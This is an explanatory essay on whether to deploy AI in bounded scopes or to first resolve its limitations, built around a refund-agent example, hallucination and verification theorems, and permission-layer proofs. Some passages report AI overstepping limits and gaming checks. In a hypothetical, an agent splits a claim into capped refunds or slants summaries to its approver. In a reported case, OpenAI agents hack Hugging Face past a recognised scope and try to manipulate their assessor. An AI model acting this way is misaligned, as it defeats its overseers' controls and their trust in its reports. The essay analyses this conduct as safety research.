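# Deploying AI in Bounded Scopes or Resolving Its Fundamental Limitations First

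## The two positions and what a deployment scope is

AI systems still make errors that nobody can predict, and nobody can yet show that a capable model will always pursue what its developers intend. There are two broad responses. Bounded deployment means using an AI system only within a deployment scope, which is a written and enforced set of limits on where the system works, what inputs it takes, what powers it has, whom it serves and who supervises it. The resolve-first position is that developers must solve a fundamental limitation before they deploy systems that have it, or before they build more capable ones. Both ideas had reached the US Congress by September 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists one planned bill that would produce guidelines for monitoring AI systems and deciding whether their actions fall under accepted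 uses, and another that would permanently ban "superintelligence".

### A refund agent

For example, a retailer might use a language model to handle refund requests. The model would read the customer's message, look up the order, compare the claim with the returns policy, and then pay, refuse or pass the case to a person. This system is an agent, which means an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools to take a series of actions, such as editing files or making payments. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* names three parts of an agent: a model that plans the steps, tools for gathering information and acting, and guardrails that govern what it does.

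For the first three months, the retailer caps each refund at $50 and has an employee approve every payment before it goes out, and little goes wrong. The retailer then removes the cap and the approval. The model and its error rate are unchanged, but a single error can now cost far more and go unnoticed for longer, so the expected loss rises.

The cautious first stage is close to what OpenAI recommends. According to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, the company advises developers to plan for human intervention early in a deployment, and gives large refunds as an example of a decision an agent should hand to a person. The focus on the early stages suggests that OpenAI expects people to intervene less later.

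Some of the agent's mistakes will be hallucinations, plausible false statements that a language model presents as fact. It might tell a customer about a 90-day returns window the shop never offered. Handing a doubtful case to an employee is an example of abstention, in which a system that is not confident enough declines to answer or act, or passes the case on. If staff find the agent useful and start forwarding it warranty claims, or complaints from a country whose consumer law nobody checked, that is scope creep, the widening of a system's use beyond the conditions for which it was tested. Unlike the removal of the cap, scope creep often happens without anyone deciding on it.

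### The dimensions of a scope

| Dimension | Refund agent at launch | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and conditions | Messages in English about one shop's orders | The same |
| Action-space | Look up orders, pay up to $50 | Look up orders, pay any sum |
| Autonomy | Proposes a refund, an employee approves it | Pays without approval |
| Users | Registered customers | The same |
| Volume | As many refunds as staff can approve | As many as customers request |
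| Reversibility | Staff can stop a mistake before payment | The shop must recover money already paid |

The retailer's two changes altered four rows of the table. The approving employee had also been limiting the volume and keeping mistakes reversible, though these tasks were probably not in the job description.

An agent's action-space is the set of actions it is technically able to take, which is determined by its tools and permissions, not its instructions. If the retailer tells the model to keep refunds under $50 but the payment tool accepts any sum, a $5,000 refund is still in the action-space, and only the model's following the instruction prevents it. If the payment software rejects everything above $50, the agent cannot issue that refund.

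Autonomy is how far an agent decides its own steps without human approval, and reducing it does not always make the agent safer. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, warns that sending every action to a human reviewer produces rubber-stamp approvals, while sending none leaves autonomy unbounded. It recommends pausing the agent only where human judgement would change the outcome, and giving the reviewer enough context to judge. The retailer's first arrangement risks rubber-stamp approvals, because an employee who approves several hundred small refunds a day may soon stop reading them.

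Where such a pause belongs often depends on whether the action can be reversed. *OpenAI Agent Design Patterns*, a summary of OpenAI's advice to developers, describes rating each tool as low, medium or high risk by how reversible its effects are, how much access it has and how much money it can move. Guidance on agents from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) similarly bases risk on the scope of the actions, their reversibility and the agent's level of autonomy. Risk also depends on how often a system is used, which is easier to forget. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that even a very small failure rate means many failures once people use a system millions of times.

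### The operational design domain

Automated driving has the most developed way of writing down a scope. SAE International's standard J3016 defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions in which a vehicle, or one of its driving features, is "specifically designed to function". *Defining the operating environment*, guidance by Hawkins from a University of York programme on the safety of autonomous systems, lists the kinds of restriction an ODD covers: environment, geography, time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. These restrictions follow from what the car can perceive and do. For example, a camera may work poorly in bright, low sunlight, and ice lengthens the stopping distance.

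Hawkins says that after describing the domain, the developer must show that the car drives safely inside it, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. A developer who cannot show enough safety inside the domain may have to shrink it. Hawkins also warns that a condition nobody thought to include in the description may be missing from the testing too, and that no published checklist guarantees completeness.

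Detection is the part that transfers least well from cars to the refund agent. A car can measure rain, but the agent receives free text, and a message that looks like an ordinary complaint can contain a forged receipt or an instruction aimed at the model.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed ODDs for AI systems in general. The scheme has five basic categories:

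- the application or domain, such as law, finance or health;
- the users and other people involved, including those whose data the system uses;
- the "vector", the surface through which a hazard can enter or spread, such as a sensor, the training data or an interface;
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and language;
- the assets at stake, including data and money.

Under the second heading, Khlaaf asks what role the human in the loop plays. Possible roles include correcting the system, bearing accountability and serving as a "warm body". Assessors look for hazards in each category and rate each hazard by severity and likelihood. Volume and reversibility are not separate categories, so assessors would have to account for them in those ratings.

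Khlaaf argues more broadly that nobody can assess the safety of a general-purpose model without an ODD, because the model has too many possible applications. Khlaaf draws a comparison with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no standard assessment covers a generic vehicle in every domain. Khlaaf therefore considers it unproductive to insist on evaluating a model for all conceivable tasks first, and says each intended use needs its own risk assessment. Khlaaf acknowledges a gap in this proposal. A risk rating requires a likelihood, and working out failure probabilities for these models is an open problem, because the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns.

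A safety case is the document that connects a scope to its evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a documented, structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given context of operation. At launch, the retailer could claim that wrong refunds will cost less than a certain sum each month. The argument would be that no refund exceeds $50 and a person approves every one, and the evidence would be test results and payment records. Once the retailer removes the cap and the approval, the argument fails, even though the test results are still accurate.

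General-purpose models also make the method harder to apply. Lee and colleagues note that developers discover what such models can do after training instead of specifying it beforehand, and that a supplier may update a model in ways the company using it can't control. The retailer could end up running a different model from the one it tested.

### Narrow systems and general models in narrow roles

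A narrow system is one that its developers trained for a single task. The retailer could have bought one, such as a program that learned from past requests to give each new request a fraud score between 0 and 1. The score could be badly wrong, but the program can't produce anything else. The refund agent instead runs on a general-purpose model, which its developer trained on broad data and which can attempt many kinds of task, including those outside the agent's scope. The model keeps whatever ability it has to write code, argue a case or follow a stranger's hidden instruction, even though its role and the software around it are narrow.

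Roman Yampolskiy, a professor at the University of Louisville, said at a conference in Seoul in September 2026 that a narrow system usually fails within a limited task, while a more general agent can fail in many more ways (Viet Nam News, 2026).

Much of the dispute between the two positions is about whether limits around a general model can make it as safe as a narrow system. People who think such limits can do this have less reason to delay deployment. For the refund agent, a hard cap in the payment tool limits the money the model can pay out, whatever else the model is capable of. But the cap doesn't restrict what the model tells customers, and a false promise about a warranty may cost the shop much more than $50.

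### Unreliability and misalignment

A system is unreliable if it does not give correct results consistently and predictably, whatever its average accuracy. An agent that handles 99 out of every 100 refunds correctly is still unreliable if nobody can predict which one it will get wrong. A system is misaligned if its behaviour or goals differ from what its developers or users intend.

A cap works well against unreliability, because an error such as misreading a date doesn't adapt to the cap, and the loss stops at $50. The cap may not be enough if training has left the agent with a strong tendency to satisfy customers by any available means, because the agent's behaviour can adapt to it. Faced with a claim for $400, the agent could issue eight refunds of $50, none of which breaks the rule. It could also describe the claim to the approving employee in whatever terms make approval likely, since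 the employee mostly sees the case through the agent's summary. A more capable system is likely to find more ways around the cap.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked the technology company Hugging Face. One of them went past a limit that it had correctly identified. Großmann quotes its output, which described the exploit as "outside intended scope", added that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it, and concluded that it should continue.

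Some limits hold whatever an agent's goals are. An agent with no direct or indirect access to a payment system cannot pay anyone. Großmann doubts that alignment has a general solution, but allows that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. Großmann also objects to inferring misalignment from a bad outcome alone, because almost any harm looks unintended in hindsight, and argues that the intention has to be fixed in advance. A written scope helps by recording part of that intention, a benefit that has little to do with containment.

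Even a perfectly aligned system could be unsafe. Khlaaf treats alignment as meeting requirements and safety as preventing harm, including harm from intended behaviour. If the retailer wants to pay as little as possible and the agent therefore turns away customers who are owed money, the agent is aligned with the retailer but harms the customers.

### Who holds which position

Khlaaf's case-by-case assessment fits the position that AI should be used now in bounded scopes, as does Singapore's framework for AI agents, which IMDA launched on 22 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) calls it the world's first governance framework specifically for AI agents. According to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*, the framework advises organisations to choose suitable uses, limit an agent's autonomy and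 its access to tools and data, and set checkpoints for human approval. Großmann reaches a similar position from a more pessimistic premise, arguing that a solution to alignment may never come and that waiting for it could delay measures society already needs.

Yampolskiy wants narrow tools now and no general superintelligence (AI more capable than humans) until someone knows how to control it. Since he believes humans cannot control such a system, his condition amounts to a ban.

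Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, favours staged gates. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and slower development at the frontier. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the plan would let the government block models that fail independent tests, and might require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. Amodei rejects a stop or a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

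The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, states on its website that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until the alignment problem is solved. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, as a first step towards an international agreement to slow down.

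Many who say "resolve first" mean only highly capable general systems, such as artificial superintelligence. MIRI's sentence, taken literally, would also cover the next version of the refund agent, but on its home page the institute asks for a moratorium on superintelligence. MIRI expects human extinction as the default result of building such a system. The Statement on Superintelligence, which PauseAI reproduces and credits with more than 110,000 signatories, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Yampolskiy is not asking anyone to withdraw existing AI. It is less clear which systems a ban would cover. According to WLRN, the one that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose would apply to systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance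 and capabilities", and people could easily disagree about which models meet that description.

One can therefore support both a cap on the refund agent and a ban on superintelligence, because the two measures apply at different points. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I.* (2026) separates slowing the development of a technology from slowing its deployment, and argues for the latter. Its model is medicine, where laboratories keep developing compounds but safety testing comes before sale. A deployment scope fits this approach, but it governs a system only once someone has put it to use. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* recounts that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, and that they also tried to manipulate the system assessing them. Amodei's gates start earlier, with a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses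 it internally.

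## Mathematical limits on reliability and verification

Researchers often cite a few theorems as proof that the limitations of AI are fundamental. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses several of them to argue that no large language model (LLM) can be correct on all "open-ended queries", so extra size or data will never eliminate hallucination. A deployment scope restricts the queries, so it matters whether each theorem still holds for a system like the refund agent, which deals with one shop's orders.

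### The diagonal argument

*Hallucination is Inevitable*, by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), contains the best-known result. They treat a language model as a computable function, meaning a procedure that a computer can carry out and that gives an output for every input string. They assume that the truth is also a computable function, with exactly one correct output per string. They say a model hallucinates if its output differs from the truth on at least one input. This definition is broader than the usual one because every wrong answer counts, plausible or not.

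The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It has four steps:

1. List all the models of some class, such as all those that finish within a certain time limit. Each stage of a model's training gets its own place in the list.
2. List all possible input strings.
3. Draw a table with a row for each model and a column for each input, and write the model's output in each cell.
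4. Define the truth by going down the diagonal. The correct output for input 0 is anything other than what model 0 gives, the correct output for input 1 is anything other than what model 1 gives, and so on.

Every model in the list is therefore wrong on at least one input. In a stronger version, the correct output for input n differs from the outputs of models 1 through n. Model 5 is then wrong on input 5 and every later input, so it makes infinitely many errors. A list can contain just one model, so for any model there is some truth function on which it fails.

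This proof defines the truth function after the models, solely to contradict them. The retailer did not write its refund policy to contradict the agent. The theorem guarantees that the agent would fail under some possible policy, but that policy may have nothing to do with the retailer's real one.

The argument also needs an unlimited supply of inputs. Suppose a scope allows only three yes-or-no questions. There are eight possible sets of answers, so a list of eight models can include one for each set, and one of those models will make no errors whatever the correct answers are. The diagonal argument fails here because it needs a different question for each model, and there are no questions left after the third. So the theorem doesn't hold in a finite domain. Finding the right model can still be very hard, since a message of 1,000 characters, with 100 choices for each character, can take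 10^2000 different forms.

Xu and colleagues draw a narrower practical conclusion than their title suggests. They say that models that learn only from input-output pairs will hallucinate when people use them as "general problem solvers". They add that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets information about the correct answers from elsewhere, such as a database. They oppose using LLMs for automatic safety-critical decisions without external aids such as guardrails, a knowledge base or human control. This supports bounded deployment more than waiting. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, also takes the theorem to mean that developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucination instead of eliminating it.

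Mohsin and colleagues add a version with a less artificial truth function. The halting problem is to determine whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. A language model that must answer yes or no will therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could store the corrections in a table, and the model and table together would solve the halting problem. Programmers do ask whether a loop will end, so this result matters more for a coding agent than for a refund agent. But the proof assumes that the model always answers, so it doesn't apply to an agent that may abstain.

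### Errors that come from training

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) studies ordinary training instead of an adversarial truth function. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate the distribution of text in a very large collection. The paper proves that this stage produces errors even if the collection contains no errors.

The proof connects writing statements with judging them. Kalai and colleagues define a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test statements are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible errors. To use a language model as the classifier, one looks at the probability that it would produce a given statement and labels the statement valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Then:

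error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when classifying) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts a tenth of all the plausible errors. Each of them has a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of what the model writes. Suppose it also wrongly rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the training distribution. A well-calibrated model must then put about a tenth of its own output below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output there, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and the rest of that tenth must be errors. These errors add to the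 ones above the threshold. The factor of 2 appears because errors and valid statements each make up half of the classification test.

The classification task is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, and a name gives no clue to the right one. A model can learn Einstein's birthday because many documents mention it, but it may not learn a birthday that appears only once, perhaps in an obituary. The share of facts that appear exactly once is also a good estimate of how much the model has never seen, by a method that goes back to Turing. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts after pretraining.

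The exact theorem subtracts correction terms that can be large. One is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model and a 20% share of one-time facts, the guaranteed minimum error rate is a little under 8% with a million examples and a little over 19% with ten billion.

As *Innovation* (2026) explains, an earlier version of this result, by Kalai and Vempala in 2024, counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the training distribution and as a hallucination if it doesn't, so a true statement missing from Wikipedia would be a hallucination for a model trained on Wikipedia. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors directly.

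Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning models that have been through pretraining and nothing else. As a counterexample, they describe a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers a fixed set of questions, such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, and well-formed sums such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. As long as its database is right, it doesn't hallucinate. The bound doesn't apply to this system because it is badly calibrated as a model of language, but that kind of calibration doesn't matter to a shop. The refund agent could answer questions about the returns window in the same way, though it would have to decline every question that isn't in the database.

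Other errors come from a weak model and disappear with a better one. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word before answering, reliably gets 1.

### Guessing and the confidence threshold

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests work against this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while abstaining scores 0, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026),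 published in *Nature* the next year, makes the same case about accuracy-based tests.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to take away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so the best policy is to answer only when confidence is above t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. At 0.75, the formula t/(1 − t) gives 3, although the paper prints 2.

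The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out a confidence threshold from the cost of an error. Suppose that handling a refund request correctly without an employee saves the retailer $4 in staff time, and handling one wrongly costs $36. A wrong decision costs nine times what a right one saves, so the agent should act alone only when it is more than 90% confident. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but that this is impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the application and its users. A written scope specifies both, so the retailer can base its threshold on the real harm. The rule works only if the model's confidence is close to its accuracy, and someone has to measure whether it is.

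An operator can also check answers against a source instead of relying on the model's confidence. In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) treats a model's internal components as bidders competing to shape an answer. When they all compete over a fact they hold in common, no way of combining them can be truthful, avoid unearned confidence, keep every relevant component involved and give the best possible answer all at once. Despite the title, Karpowicz says this isn't a proof that every model or every query must fail. Karpowicz also proves that, under stated conditions, a computer can check whether an answer stays within a body of evidence approved by someone outside the model. For the refund agent, a program could compare the returns window in a draft reply with the one in the shop's policy. If the policy document gives an outdated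 window, a reply that matches it will pass the check but be false.

### Open and closed worlds

In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) accepts that Xu and colleagues' theorems are valid but thinks they explain the wrong thing. Real inputs and outputs have limited length, so there are finitely many of them, and a model with enough data and resources could in theory learn them all. Bowen Xu also objects to the assumption that each question has one correct answer, which makes even "I don't know" an error.

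The paper instead attributes the problem to the conditions in which a system is used. In a closed world, the situations a system meets resemble those it learned from, and more data can make errors rare. In an open world, space, time and tasks have no limits, and past experience may not apply. Bowen Xu gives the example of Bertrand Russell's turkey, which has been fed every morning and expects to be fed again on the day it is slaughtered. Some hallucinations contradict facts in the training data, and developers can correct these. Others come from generalising wrongly to new cases, and in an open world no finite amount of experience rules them out.

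The argument that reliability has mathematical limits is mostly an old philosophical argument about induction, supported by a theorem that no learning method is best for all possible problems. It doesn't give an error rate, but it does explain why limiting a system's scope might help. Bowen Xu says that hallucinations can often become "rare or negligible" where tasks and conditions are sufficiently constrained. Using a second model to screen the first one's answers doesn't have the same effect, because the second model must also generalise to cases it has never seen.

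The refund agent's world is only partly closed, because the retailer can limit the agent to registered customers and one shop's orders but can't stop customers from inventing new kinds of forged receipt. Bowen Xu would reject, as a model for general intelligence, the database that answers "I don't know" to everything unfamiliar, since an intelligent system should work out 1 × 2 without having stored the answer. Such a limited system may still be acceptable to a retailer that only wants correct refunds.

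### Why verification is hard

Even a system that makes no errors may be impossible to verify, meaning that nobody can prove in advance that it will behave correctly. The basic result is Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of what a program does, such as never paying out more than $50. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

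No checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will ever pay more than $50, because such a checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program, we can write a new one that first runs the old program in isolation and then pays $51. The new program pays more than $50 only if the old one stops, so we could use the checker to determine whether any program stops.

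Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) show in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary model, whether its outputs will always satisfy a given test of alignment. A particular model may still be easy to verify. Melo and colleagues argue that developers should build systems from components and operations already proved to be aligned, instead of trying to prove alignment afterwards.

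Limits on input and running time also change the problem. In the 2024 preprint of their paper, Melo and colleagues consider a neural network that takes an input of L bits and always stops. A checker could try all 2^L inputs, so the question is decidable. A model running in a loop as an agent may never stop, but a fixed limit on the number of steps would force it to. Even then, there can be far more inputs than any computer could try. A customer message of 40 characters, at eight bits each, has about 2 × 10^96 possible forms.

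A cleverer method might avoid trying every input, but Großmann collects results suggesting that no method will be fast in all cases:

| What someone wants to verify | Difficulty | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| Simple properties of a neural network made of ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero | NP-complete | A violation is quick to confirm, but every known method can take exponential time to find one |
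| Whether a finite system obeys a rule about the order of events, such as "never pay before approval" | PSPACE-complete | A moderate amount of memory is enough, but every known method can take exponential time |
| Simple properties of a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models | EXPSPACE-complete | The memory needed can grow exponentially |
| Non-trivial properties of an unrestricted program's behaviour | Undecidable | No algorithm works for every program |

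Monitoring a system while it runs has limits too. Großmann cites a proof that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no algorithm can always decide whether an action will cause harm. Another result shows that it is possible to build language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Because of these results and experiments on existing systems, Großmann doubts that anyone can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions. The results describe the worst case, and Großmann says they don't make every restricted system hard to verify. Großmann gives restricting an agent to approved actions as one example of a target that people can specify.

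A proof about a system may also no longer apply after the system changes. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) shows that, for systems that rewrite their own code, no algorithm can always determine whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. Adding a second AI system as supervisor doesn't solve this, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would also be general and need auditing. Automatic certification can last only for systems whose behaviour no longer changes through such rewrites, which Gumbau Mezquita calls "narrow" systems. The label is a little misleading, since a general-purpose model that nobody updates would also qualify. For the retailer, a proof would likewise no longer apply after a supplier's update.

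### Verifying a permission layer

The retailer can avoid much of this difficulty by proving something about the payment software instead of the model. Suppose that the agent can't pay anyone directly. It sends a request, with an order number and an amount, to a small program called a permission layer. The layer records what it has already paid, and it approves a request only if all of these conditions hold:

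- the order exists and the amount is above zero;
- total refunds on that order, including this one, would be at most $50;
- total refunds that day, including this one, would be at most $2,000.

The agent passes all other requests to an employee. The retailer wants to prove that the agent can never pay out more than $2,000 in a day without involving an employee.

The total starts each day at zero, which is within the limit. The layer approves a request only if the new total would be at most $2,000, and rejecting a request leaves the total unchanged. The total therefore stays within the limit after any number of requests, in any order. The same reasoning proves that payments on a single order never total more than $50, so the agent cannot split a $400 claim into eight payments.

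The proof does not depend on the model, so it holds even if the model is unreliable, misaligned or controlled by a fraudster. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because the retailer is checking one short program, not every possible program. A computer could also check the daily limit by brute force. If the amount is a whole number of cents from 0 to 65,535 and the daily total runs from 0 to 200,000 cents, there are about 13 billion combinations, which an ordinary computer can check quickly.

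Melo and colleagues describe a general form of this design, in which a judge program inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a safe default. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives the reason for placing the judge outside the model. A model that samples its outputs can't guarantee validity by itself if it has any chance of producing an invalid one, but a deterministic checker can reject every invalid output. Proof checkers in mathematics rely on the same principle.

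The guarantee holds only if the agent has no other way to move money, the agent cannot edit the layer's records, and the layer handles requests one at a time. If the layer checks two $20 requests at once against a total of $1,980, it may approve both and bring the total to $2,020.

The proof shows that the retailer can't lose more than $60,000 to automatic refunds in a 30-day month, but it doesn't show that any refund goes to the right person. Melo and colleagues say that the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge. "At most $50" is easy to write as a program, but "a fair decision" and "a message that doesn't mislead the customer" aren't. A permission layer therefore suits agents whose dangerous actions pass through a few structured requests.

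### Failure rates and the case for waiting

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often a system will fail in use. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that a model can hallucinate on infinitely many inputs and still almost never hallucinate. For example, suppose the first question on an endless list comes up half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many questions, but only about once in a million queries.

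Suzuki and colleagues show that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small, whatever the truth function is. Their proof uses a program that memorises answers, and the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with input length. They also show that no method can do much better without assumptions about language. The training answers must be correct, and the training questions must come from the same distribution as users' questions, so the result again assumes a closed world. It responds to the diagonal argument but doesn't show how to build a reliable model.

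Low failure rates are also less reassuring when someone is looking for the failures. A fraudster who finds one message that fools the refund agent will send it repeatedly, so an input that was one in a million becomes common. This is one reason why *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) holds that safety claims must concern the worst case, and that the 0.1% of cases where a system fails are more informative than a 99.9% score. The permission layer meets that standard for the amount of money lost, but no theorem here establishes that the agent's judgement meets it.

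The theorems also provide only weak support for delay. A limit that applies to every computable model will still apply in ten years, so a rule that nobody may deploy AI until the limit disappears is a permanent ban. Gumbau Mezquita likewise describes a structural conflict between generality and lasting certificates of safety, which better engineering will not resolve. A permanent ban on some systems may still be right, but it has to be justified by how much harm they could do.

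Waiting makes more sense for problems the theorems leave open. Developers can change how they grade models, replace models that can't count letters, and build more systems from parts they have already verified. They would need experiments to find out how much any of these changes would reduce failures.

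## Arguments about misalignment, usefulness and competition

A permission layer limits an existing model. Several writers have gone further and proposed building different kinds of AI that would need less containment. Their proposals make up most of the conceptual case for bounded systems. No proofs or experiments support these arguments, so their strength depends on their assumptions.

### Tools, services and gates

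Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in a 2012 critique of the institute now called MIRI. MIRI expected advanced AI to be an agent that would pursue its goals in every domain, so people would be safe only if they gave it the right goals or could still correct it. Karnofsky thought developers were more likely to build something like a very capable Google Maps.

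Mateusz's *Bounded AI might be viable* quotes Karnofsky's central argument, which compares a tool with an agent. Both programs first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The tool then shows the user that action, its likely results and some alternatives, whereas the agent carries the action out. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate these two steps in nearly all modern software, so they can build a program that calculates the action without carrying it out.

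Karnofsky concluded that such a tool would not want anything or have any reason to deceive anyone, though it might misread a question and rank a bad answer first. Mateusz points to counterarguments, including a parable about a prediction machine called Predict-O-Matic. Because its training rewards accurate forecasts, the machine drifts towards self-fulfilling ones, such as a forecast of a bank run, which can start one. A system that only displays results can therefore have large effects through the people who read them.

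Eric Drexler's 2019 report on "Comprehensive AI Services" proposed many AI services instead of a single tool. Each service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for example, translates a document within a set computing budget and deadline, then stops. Drexler argued that a large enough collection of services, including some that develop new services, could do what people expect from general AI without any single system pursuing open-ended goals. The refund agent fits this description if each request is a separate job, but less well if the retailer tells it to keep refund costs down and leaves it running for a year.

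The physicist Anthony Aguirre draws the boundary by how fully an AI system combines autonomy, generality and high capability. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, gives examples of systems with only one of these properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and the Go program AlphaGo is highly capable. Systems with two are more useful and riskier, and Aguirre would allow them if a major effort went into managing them. Aguirre would ban systems that have all three in full, including superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans at most tasks.

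The refund agent is fairly general and, once the retailer removes the approval step, fairly autonomous. Its capability depends on the supplier, so each time the supplier upgrades the model, the agent comes closer to combining generality, autonomy and capability, even if the retailer changes nothing.

Aguirre also wants guarantees for whatever autonomy a system has. A guarantee here is a probability for some event, with a reason to believe that probability is right. One example is the proof that automatic refunds can't exceed the daily limit. On whether people can manage powerful tools, Aguirre answers "a clear...maybe", and only while the tools stay about as powerful as the best systems at the time of writing.

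### The Bounded AI proposal

*Bounded AI might be viable*, which Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, is the most detailed of these proposals. Mateusz starts from the pessimistic assumption that nobody will pause AI development or solve alignment in time, then asks whether developers could get most of the benefits of superintelligence from systems too limited to cause a catastrophe.

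Mateusz imagines a space with one dimension for each capability, such as chemistry, persuasion or hacking. In one region of this space, a system's combination of capabilities would let it have effects that nobody can limit or stop. The "Goldilocks Zone" lies between this region and a lower threshold, above which systems deliver a large share of the benefits. A system in the zone would have uneven capabilities. It might be superhuman at chemistry but poor at persuasion, and it could leave the zone if its persuasion improved enough, even if its chemistry stayed the same.

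As Mateusz says, it is a conjecture that the zone exists and is large enough to be useful. It would be false if every combination of capabilities that delivers the benefits were also dangerous. The best evidence for it is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It has removed bottlenecks in biology and could not cause an existential catastrophe on its own.

The proposal then describes each system with a table of four cells. For effects inside the system's domain and effects outside it, the developer states how large they can be and whether people can interrupt them. For the refund agent with its permission layer, the table might look like this:

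| | Limit on the effects | Can people interrupt them? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain (refunds on the shop's orders) | $50 per order and $2,000 a day without an employee | Yes, by switching off the payment tool, though the shop must recover money already paid |
| Outside the domain | None, if a message can pass one customer's data to another | No, because nobody can recall the data |

A system counts as Bounded AI if we can conclude from its four entries that using it won't cause unacceptable damage. Mateusz wants the tighter limits outside the domain, where people have less control. The retailer has done the opposite, because money is easier to cap than text. The retailer could fix the second row by stopping the agent from reading any record except the current customer's.

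The proposal limits each system's permissions and also lists capabilities that it must lack. A laboratory assistant that searches for drugs would need to understand the scientific literature and design experiments. It should not be good at modelling human psychology, or at the computer engineering it would need to copy itself elsewhere. A trustworthy outside party, either a person or a program without AI, would check each experiment before it went ahead.

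### Safety as a property of the deployment

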